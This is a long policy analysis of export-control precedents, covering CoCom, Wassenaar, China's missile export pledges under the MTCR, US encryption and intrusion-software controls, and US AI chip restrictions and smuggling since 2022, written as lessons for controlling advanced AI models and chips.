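The embargo probably mattered most for expensive machines that few companies made. In 1974 President Nixon barred the sale of the largest computers to communist countries. Weiss writes that Soviet spies never obtained designs for a supercomputer and that Soviet scientists could not build one. The National Academies considered a complete embargo possible only for costly items that existed in small numbers, such as supercomputers. A few diverted manufacturing machines could help a country make many other goods, while a few units of an ordinary product had little military value. If the Pentagon's figures for microelectronics are right, Soviet purchases of such machines cut the Western lead by about six years, and stricter controls could have preserved more of it.

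None of these studies estimates how much of the lag the embargo caused. CoCom was in force for almost the whole history of Soviet computing, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The evidence suggests that Soviet policy and industry caused most of the general lag, while the embargo added some years to it in supercomputers and chipmaking. CoCom also had an advantage that a control on AI may lack, because the Soviet Union was not a rival supplier. Galeev and Sastry note that Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, so buyers elsewhere had no Soviet alternative to Western machines.

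### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1996 its members joined Russia and other states in founding the Wassenaar Arrangement, which aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of conventional arms and dual-use technology and does not name an enemy. It now has 42 members. China, a major exporter, is not a member and so has no obligations under it.

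The members agree on common control lists, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. They report certain refusals to one another. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, it must tell the group, but the others cannot block the sale. The veto that CoCom members held over exceptions no longer exists, though adding or removing a list item still requires consensus, as it did under CoCom.

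That rule left Russia with a veto over new controls after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and became the target of sweeping Western export restrictions. Members have continued to agree on technical amendments but have found it much harder to adopt new controls on important emerging technologies. Western governments blame Russian obstruction.

Some members have responded by adopting matching controls under their own laws. Spain, France, Britain and Canada introduced very similar restrictions on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its national list, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. The European Union added several such items to its common list in 2025. Separate American arrangements with the Netherlands and Japan cover more chipmaking equipment.

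Matching controls avoid the Russian veto, and the licence waiver rewards governments that adopt them. They also let a small group of producers act without waiting for states that make nothing comparable. But each government can change its rules alone, and none can block another's sale as CoCom members could. The controls therefore depend on these governments continuing to see the same danger, while many of their companies want to sell to China.

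## Missile exports and China's promises of restraint

China did not belong to the supplier regime for missiles either, but from 1991 the United States pressed it to follow the regime's rules anyway. China promised to do so several times, and Washington lifted sanctions in return. American assessments indicate that the Chinese government eventually stopped transferring complete missiles that the rules cover. Chinese companies, however, kept selling parts, materials and production equipment.

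### A regime without inspectors or penalties

France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States began talks on missile exports in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined later. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. The founders wanted to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, which they defined as missiles able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR now has 35 members.

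The members divide controlled goods into two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I contains complete missiles and drones above the threshold and their main subsystems. Members should refuse to sell these except on rare occasions, and they may never export factories for making them. Category II contains less sensitive and dual-use components, which members have more freedom to sell.

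The regime is a set of voluntary guidelines. It has no inspectors, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that it has no penalties for a member that sells controlled goods. Each government decides on its own exports and tells the others what it has refused to sell. American law, however, requires Washington to sanction foreign companies and governments for certain missile sales. Enforcement against China therefore depended mainly on the United States.

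### The M-11 missiles and the first promises

The M-11 is a Chinese ballistic missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which puts it just inside Category I. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan. The sanctions affected exports of satellites, supercomputers and missile technology (Kan 2002, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). One of the two companies, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also launched foreign satellites commercially, so Washington could reward or punish it by granting or withholding licences for American satellites.

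China gave a tentative assurance in November 1991 that it would abide by the regime and repeated it in February 1992. Washington waived the sanctions in March. In November 1992, China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan, according to 1998 Senate testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center. President George H. W. Bush had approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan in September, but Kan (2015), in a later edition of the same report, thinks China had probably already planned the delivery, rather than making it in retaliation.

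The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993, though only for M-11 components, and in October 1994 it made a similar bargain. Under the joint statement, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States would first lift its sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the regime's threshold. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, remarked that history had repeated itself.

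### What the promises left open

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so an exporter could claim to respect the 300-kilometre limit by quoting the range with a heavy one. The words "inherently capable" ruled out that argument for ballistic missiles but did not restrict smaller weapons. China sold Iran the C-802, an anti-ship cruise missile that carries 165 kilograms for 120 kilometres. The sale broke none of the regime's rules, although American officials saw the missiles as a direct threat to their forces in the region.

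Washington sought a separate promise on these missiles, and President Jiang Zemin gave one in January 1998. Defense Secretary William Cohen said in July 2000 that China had kept the promise with regard to shipments to Iran. A month later the CIA reported that China and others had helped Iran develop the capacity to produce such missiles itself.

The argument over components lasted longer. *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the 1994 ban covered components and was "not ambiguous". But the clause in which China gave up exports mentions only missiles, and *China and Arms*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from the same month, warned that China could exploit the ambiguity. The regime consists of guidelines and an annex that lists the controlled items. The State Department said in 1996 that China had committed to both,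 but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. Without the annex, the two governments had no shared list of the components China was supposed to withhold.

It was also unclear who was responsible for a sale. Many of the exporters were state-owned, but American sanctions usually targeted companies, not the government. George Tenet, the CIA director, told the Senate in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own and that the government condoned some of their activities. The United States sanctioned the trader Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 over missile technology for Iran, and finally offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Kan notes that China did not arrest him, although foreign reporters had contacted him. This suggests that,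 at least in his case, China lacked the will to act more than it lacked information.

### Eight years to a finding

Some of the ambiguity also suited Washington. If it had found that China sold complete missiles, American law would have required the harsher Category I sanctions, which from March 1999 would also have stopped American satellite exports to China.

The Pentagon reported in 1997 that Pakistan had acquired short-range ballistic missiles from China. The State Department said the next year that it had not determined whether China had transferred M-11s. According to one press explanation, the administration held back because the missiles were still in crates at a Pakistani air base. In September 1999 the US intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles, and the State Department replied within days that it needed a high standard of evidence. Senate critics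 accused the administration of deliberately delaying the paperwork.

The Clinton administration made the finding on 21 November 2000, eight years after the delivery, and waived the sanctions the same day in exchange for another Chinese promise. American intelligence had evidence of the M-11s long before 2000, so most of the delay came from reluctance to act on it.

### The promise of 2000 and the control list

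This time China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. This was broader than its 1994 promise, because it covered help with development as well as finished missiles. China also promised to publish a list of missile-related and dual-use goods that companies would need a licence to export. Less than an hour after the announcement, the State Department said it would resume reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, a process it had suspended in February, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

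Within months, a Chinese company had reportedly sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan. In September 2001 the George W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on the company, the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. Under a provision named after Senator Jesse Helms, the sanctions also covered Chinese government work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, so the whole Chinese space industry lost access to American satellites because of one company's sales. In February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, urged China to stop exempting contracts signed before the promise.

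China published its control list on 25 August 2002, just before an American official arrived to prepare a presidential summit. The list closely followed the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, so the two governments now defined controlled components in similar ways. But the Chinese regulations omitted the regime's strong presumption against selling complete Category I missiles. Kan reads the timing as a sign that Beijing treated export controls more as part of its relations with Washington than as a commitment to an international standard.

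In 2004 China applied to join the regime, which admits new members only by consensus. American officials had debated for years whether China should join. Supporters expected China to cooperate more if it helped write the rules. Opponents feared that it would block tighter controls, gain access to shared intelligence and escape some American sanctions. Russia's later obstruction in the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests that it was reasonable to fear that a member would block tighter controls.

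The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit China at their meeting in Seoul in October 2004. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the Chinese were "not there yet" (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*, 2004). The United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies in the weeks before the meeting, and Beijing replied that such penalties would not help cooperation. The members avoided the question at their next annual meeting, according to SpaceNews, and China is still outside the regime.

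### Whether the trade narrowed or moved

American assessments after each promise differ sharply between complete missiles and everything else.

| Chinese promise | Complete missiles afterwards | Components and production help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 34 M-11s delivered to Pakistan in November 1992 | M-11 components for Pakistan, which led to the sanctions of 1993 |
| 1994 | No further M-11 deliveries to Pakistan reported | Blueprints and equipment for a missile plant in Pakistan; a reported deal in 1996 to sell Iran parts for missile guidance |
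| 2000 | Chinese government no longer transferring complete systems | Components for Pakistan in 2001; controlled items for Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan as late as 2018 |

On one reading, sanctions and inducements narrowed the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a briefing on nuclear and missile proliferation, cites official American reports indicating that the Chinese government has stopped transferring complete missile systems. Kan adds that by 2006 some of the sanctioned state companies were seeking American training in export controls and setting up compliance programmes, which she takes as evidence that the sanctions had hurt their business. But in 2011 one of those companies, the arms maker NORINCO, joined two others in trying to sell $200 million worth of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite United Nations sanctions.

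On the other reading, China moved the trade into components, dual-use goods and know-how, which are harder to trace and easier to explain as civilian. The missile plant is the best evidence for this. Work on it reportedly began in 1995, the year after China promised to stop exporting missiles. American analysts disagreed about whether it would make whole M-11s or only some major parts. The regime's members may not export such factories at all, because a factory can keep adding missiles to an arsenal. The CIA reported that by the first half of 2001 Chinese organisations were helping Pakistan with serial production of short-range missiles and with a new medium-range one.

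The two readings are compatible, since China could give up one kind of sale and continue another. But much of the later trade continued an old business rather than replacing missile sales, because Chinese companies were already selling M-11 components before the first promise. Only the help with production looks like a substitute for the missiles China had agreed not to sell.

The component trade has also continued despite two decades of Chinese regulations. Washington raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022, and most remained unresolved, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The State Department's compliance reports for 2024 and 2025 do not discuss Chinese missile transfers, but in April 2026 the department called Chinese companies a major source of equipment and technology for Iran's ballistic missile programme (The Washington Times, 2026).

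None of these assessments estimates how long a delay the controls caused. Pakistan had complete M-11s within six years of the regime's founding. China's restraint after 1994 may have prevented further sales, but Pakistan soon had another supplier. In April 1998 it tested the Ghauri, a medium-range missile based on a North Korean design. China's promise therefore limited Pakistan's access to missiles above the threshold for at most three and a half years, while Pakistan already had the M-11s.

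### The founders' own exceptions

The regime applies the same threshold to drones as to missiles, so large armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fall into Category I. From 2017 the United States proposed looser rules for slower drones and revised its proposals several times to meet other members' objections. In July 2020, without their agreement, it announced that it would treat certain drones flying no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, writes that American arms manufacturers had lobbied for years for such a change. The Biden administration kept the policy.

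The second Trump administration went further in September 2025, when it decided to review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Reuters (2025) reported that the decision could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. In *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, Kuramitsu (2025) cites an unnamed official who said the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China". This is an argument from foreign availability, and press and expert reports do name China as an exporter of Category I drones, despite its promise to follow the guidelines.

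The American case also rests on non-commercial arguments. Armed forces use these drones widely for surveillance, and two studies by the research organisation RAND played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, worried more about the precedent, and warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles. In January 2025 a presidential memorandum allowed the United States to export missiles above the threshold to more countries, according to the Arms Control Association.

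The United States announced its exceptions openly, while China delivered the M-11s in secret after promising to follow the rules. Still, the United States had punished China for breaking the guidelines, then reinterpreted them once its own companies were losing sales because of them. The other members could object but could not stop it, because the regime leaves every export decision to the exporting government.

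## Export controls on encryption and hacking software

A computer program needs to leave a country only once, whereas China had to build and ship every missile it sold, and intelligence agencies could watch for the shipments. Anyone who has a copy of a program can make more at almost no cost, and the original owner still has the program and may not notice the copying. The United States faced this problem when it restricted exports of strong encryption, as did the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement when they added hacking tools to their control list in 2013.

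### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. Until the 1970s, encryption was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then academics began publishing their own methods, and in 1977 the government adopted a cipher designed by IBM, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its unclassified data. The NSA hoped for legal limits on research, but *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts that the committee studying the question proposed only that researchers submit their papers voluntarily.

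Export law gave the government more control. The United States classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Officials argued that encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. The law on munitions, unlike the law on dual-use goods, did not require officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad. CoCom's members also treated encryption as a munition, but their policies varied widely, and Denmark had no controls.

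In July 1992 the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to let companies export mass-market programs that used either of two approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. The NSA had previously blocked even some antivirus software, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Critics quoted in Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* warned that such short keys would create a false sense of security.

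### The arithmetic of a 40-bit key

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each additional bit doubles that number. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one and will on average find the right one after trying half of them.

Three public contests showed how fast such a search could run. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg 1997) announced that in January 1997 a student at Berkeley had found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 idle computers to test 100 billion keys an hour. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Six months later the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together tested 245 billion keys a second, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, and found another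 DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

| Search speed | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key | Average time, 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion keys an hour (1997) | 5.5 hours | 41 years | 2 × 10²³ years |
| 88 billion keys a second (1998) | 6 seconds | 4.7 days | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 245 billion keys a second (1999) | 2 seconds | 1.7 days | 2 × 10¹⁹ years |

Search speeds would vary somewhat between ciphers, but even the fastest search for a 128-bit key would take more than a billion times the age of the universe. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, searching for a 128-bit key would cost as much after 132 years as searching for a 40-bit key did in 1996.

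Exporters had no technical reason to limit keys to 40 bits. Blaze and colleagues found that 128-bit encryption typically needs little more computing than 40-bit encryption, and that a $400 circuit board could recover 40-bit keys for about eight cents each.

The limit was a compromise for the NSA too. Its equipment had to select messages to record within a fraction of a second, and Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have obstructed this if widely used.

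### PGP and the printed code

The best-known leak came before the 1992 agreement. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than 40 bits. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) says he worked without funding and hurried to release it because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to messages. PGP appeared on the internet that June and soon spread abroad. Programmers around the world rewrote it, and by late 1994 little of Zimmermann's own code remained.

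The government could discover this leak without spies because PGP was publicly available. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. He maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, and the prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). He thought the publicity had made the program more popular.

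Encryption code could be lawfully exported in print. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge it. The State Department allowed the export of another book containing encryption code, but refused when the engineer Philip Karn asked to export the same code on a diskette. A federal court upheld the refusal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts.

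In 1997 activists bought the source code of PGP 5 in 12 printed volumes and took them to Norway to scan all 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that a copy of the program, presumably exported illegally, was already on a Dutch server. The scanning therefore gave Europeans a legal copy of a program they could already download.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials said he needed one for his program, his academic paper and a set of instructions in plain English, though they later dropped the claim about the paper. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the rules violated his First Amendment right to free speech.

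The government treated posting code online as an export if foreigners could reach it, so Bernstein needed a licence before he could publish. Officials could refuse one on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, with no firm deadline or court review. The district court ruled for Bernstein several times, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that source code was a form of expression because people write it to be read. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

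The appeals court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could hear the case, but sent the case back to the district court after the government relaxed its rules. In 2003 the district court ruled for the government because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In a similar case, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether national security could still justify the controls.

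### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

The Clinton administration tried to trade longer keys for government access. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let authorities recover the keys. The administration dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine had shown that 56-bit keys were also too weak. In December 1998, the Wassenaar members agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, but each government still decided which exports to allow.

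In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would loosen the controls much further, and the change took effect on 14 January 2000. American companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers abroad after a technical review, except in seven states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did sales of products meant to protect national communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

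Pressure from Congress probably determined when the administration relaxed the controls. A bill to relax them had 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives and had passed through five committees, though two of them had rewritten it to keep strict controls. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. Diffie and Landau also attribute the change to the growth of online commerce, the risk of a Supreme Court defeat and the armed forces' wish to buy secure commercial products. They particularly emphasise open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. If an open-source American operating system were exported without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it.

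### What the controls achieved

Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the encryption controls failed. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and he supported Bernstein in court. He had little reason to exaggerate the policy's success, so this judgement deserves some weight.

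The controls worked mainly through mass-market products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining two versions that had to work together was expensive. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption at home too, where no law limited it. Diffie and Landau conclude that officials came to value the export rules at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad. Most people use whatever protection comes with a product, so PGP did little for them.

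The length of the delay therefore depended on the user. By 1991 anyone willing to install PGP could have strong encryption, while buyers of ordinary American software waited until about 2000. The controls were only partly responsible for that wait, since few American customers demanded better security, as Diffie and Landau concede. Not all foreign products were strong either. A December 1997 count, cited by EFF, found 281 foreign products that used DES, which was too weak by then.

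American companies lost sales, and their customers at home and abroad got weaker protection. Some of that weakness outlasted the rules. A browser and a website have to agree on a cipher that both support, so engineers in the 1990s included "export-grade" options to let exported browsers connect to American sites. Many site operators never removed these options.

In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an attacker who controls part of the network tricks a modern browser and a website into using export-grade keys. The attacker can then break the keys and read or alter the traffic. DROWN, disclosed in 2016, also exploited export-grade ciphers, and its discoverers estimated that a third of all websites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable. Software makers and site operators had to fix a weakness that had served no purpose since the export limit ended.

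### The control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added tools for "intrusion software" to their dual-use list. Researchers had found spyware from European companies, including FinFisher and Hacking Team, on the devices of dissidents and journalists. The members defined intrusion software as code that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate such code, and the technology for developing it, but not the code itself, so a victim who carried an infected phone abroad broke no rule.

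Security researchers objected that they needed the same technology. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and sends it with an explanation to the software's maker. The new entry could require a licence for this if the maker was in another country. When the United States proposed its own version in May 2015, companies and researchers warned that they might need licences even to discuss flaws with foreign colleagues in the same office. The government abandoned the draft and asked the other members to renegotiate.

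In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident from its export controls. They also narrowed the software entry from tools that "operate" intrusion software to those that command and control it, and exempted programs that only install authorised updates. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

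The entry gave governments a legal means to act against spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But governments can still approve sales under a licensing rule. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but applies similar lists, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to many foreign governments. These cases do not show how many sales the entry prevented.

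*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the 2013 Wassenaar entry on hacking software the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. Encryption software seems at least as close, since Wassenaar members already controlled it. The 2013 entry is more useful as a warning about definitions, because a rule against AI models that can find and exploit flaws would also cover the models defenders use to find and repair flaws.

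### How model weights differ from ordinary software

Like PGP, published model weights can't be recalled, and anyone can copy and modify them. The short-lived US rule of January 2025 on model weights avoided part of this problem by covering only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Its main obligations never took effect, so it provided no evidence of whether such a control could work.

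A copy of a frontier model is much harder to run than a copy of PGP, which ran on an ordinary personal computer. Just storing the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. This keeps most individuals from running the model on their own machines, but a company or government can buy the chips, and others can rent them. Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, which makes secret use hard to detect.

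Model weights also lose their value faster than encryption software does. A good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s still withstands a search of its keys, so a single leak of the software could give users lasting protection. A stolen or published model falls behind as developers release better ones, and its holder cannot produce the next generation by copying it. That requires new training, which takes far more chips than running the model. Volunteers could improve PGP on their own computers, but they could not train a frontier model on them. A state that loses control of one model's weights may therefore still be able to slow a rival's next model by withholding chips.

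The law may also protect model weights less than source code. The Ninth Circuit's majority stressed that source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans". Programmers cannot read a model's billions or trillions of weights in this way, so the free-speech argument for publishing them is weaker, although a court could find other grounds to protect publication.

A control's purpose matters as much as these technical differences. The NSA benefited as long as most foreign communications remained easy to read, even if some people used PGP. A government trying to keep a dangerous model from terrorists gains much less from a control that stops most people, because one group with a working copy could cause the harm it fears.

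## Advanced AI chips and rented computing power since 2022

Chips have to be physically shipped, and since October 2022 the United States has relied mainly on withholding them to slow AI development in China. It has changed the rules almost every year, sometimes to loosen them. Chinese developers have trained competitive models throughout, using weaker chips allowed by the rules, smuggled banned chips, and banned chips rented in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to block these rentals.

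### Few makers, many resellers

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, as well as those of Nvidia's main American competitors. The most advanced factories print the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML's engineers and spare parts, so a stolen one would be very hard to run without the company's help. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it.

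Because of this concentration, a few governments can restrict the means of making chips. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government has not granted a licence. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules on other chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American pressure. The United States also claims control over chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia. CoCom's members resented similar American claims during the Cold War, but they could often buy a comparable product elsewhere.

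Finished chips are harder to control because they pass from Nvidia to server makers, resellers and data centre operators in dozens of countries. Limits on access depend on all of them complying.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. The Commerce Department measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The thresholds were a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 slightly exceeded the TPP threshold and met the one for link speed.

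Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower link between chips. It later sold them the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100. These sales were the first leak in the controls, and they were lawful and public. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from the test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this and other changes as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but fast memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

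| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025; under licence from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

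### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of the Biden administration, officials were as worried about third countries as about direct sales. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. It would have let companies in 18 close allies buy freely and blocked almost all sales to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Most other countries would have had a national ceiling equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although approved data centre operators could exceed it. The ceilings would have limited how many chips any one of these countries could resell or rent out.

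The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 30,000 H100s roughly three months. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Closed models would therefore have dropped out of the control as open-weight models overtook them, which built foreign availability into the rule.

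Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the decision to protests from industry and allied governments. The administration took eighteen months to issue the replacement it had promised.

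The withdrawal also cast doubt on whether exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as they had since November 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, did not confirm that the requirement still applied until 31 May 2026, so for a year a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could plausibly argue that it needed no licence. The bureau let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that it did not define the term.

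### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, and that the government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the decision into effect in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review.

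The administration gave up another control during trade talks. In November 2025, it suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Such concessions make it hard for other governments to tell whether a rule is meant to protect American security or to give the United States something to give up in negotiations.

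Beijing did not take full advantage of the H200 decision. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that it discouraged Chinese developers from buying the chip to steer demand towards Chinese manufacturers, even though the H200 beats the domestic alternatives. They take this as the clearest sign that China is not racing towards general AI at any cost. But Washington had reversed itself repeatedly within a year, which gave Beijing good reason to avoid relying on American chips. Chinese developers could also do without the H200 more easily while they could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad.

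### Smuggling

By mid-2023 reporters had found restricted Nvidia chips on sale in the electronics markets of Shenzhen. Larger shipments generally go through a company in a third country, which orders servers, declares itself the final user and sends them on.

Estimates of how many restricted AI chips have reached China are rough. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used reported cases and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. The most recent figure is larger and covers a longer period. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, use data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis, and find that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

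An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and Nvidia's newer B200 needs about 2 kilowatts. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. This is five to eight times the median estimate for 2024 alone, which is plausible for a trade that has lasted more than three years and probably grown. However, SemiAnalysis sells its data, and outsiders cannot readily check it.

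Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false shipping papers. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

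The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If a tenth of them did, their value would be more than seven times that of the Texas case. Checking such buyers requires inspectors, but Grunewald and Fist noted that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

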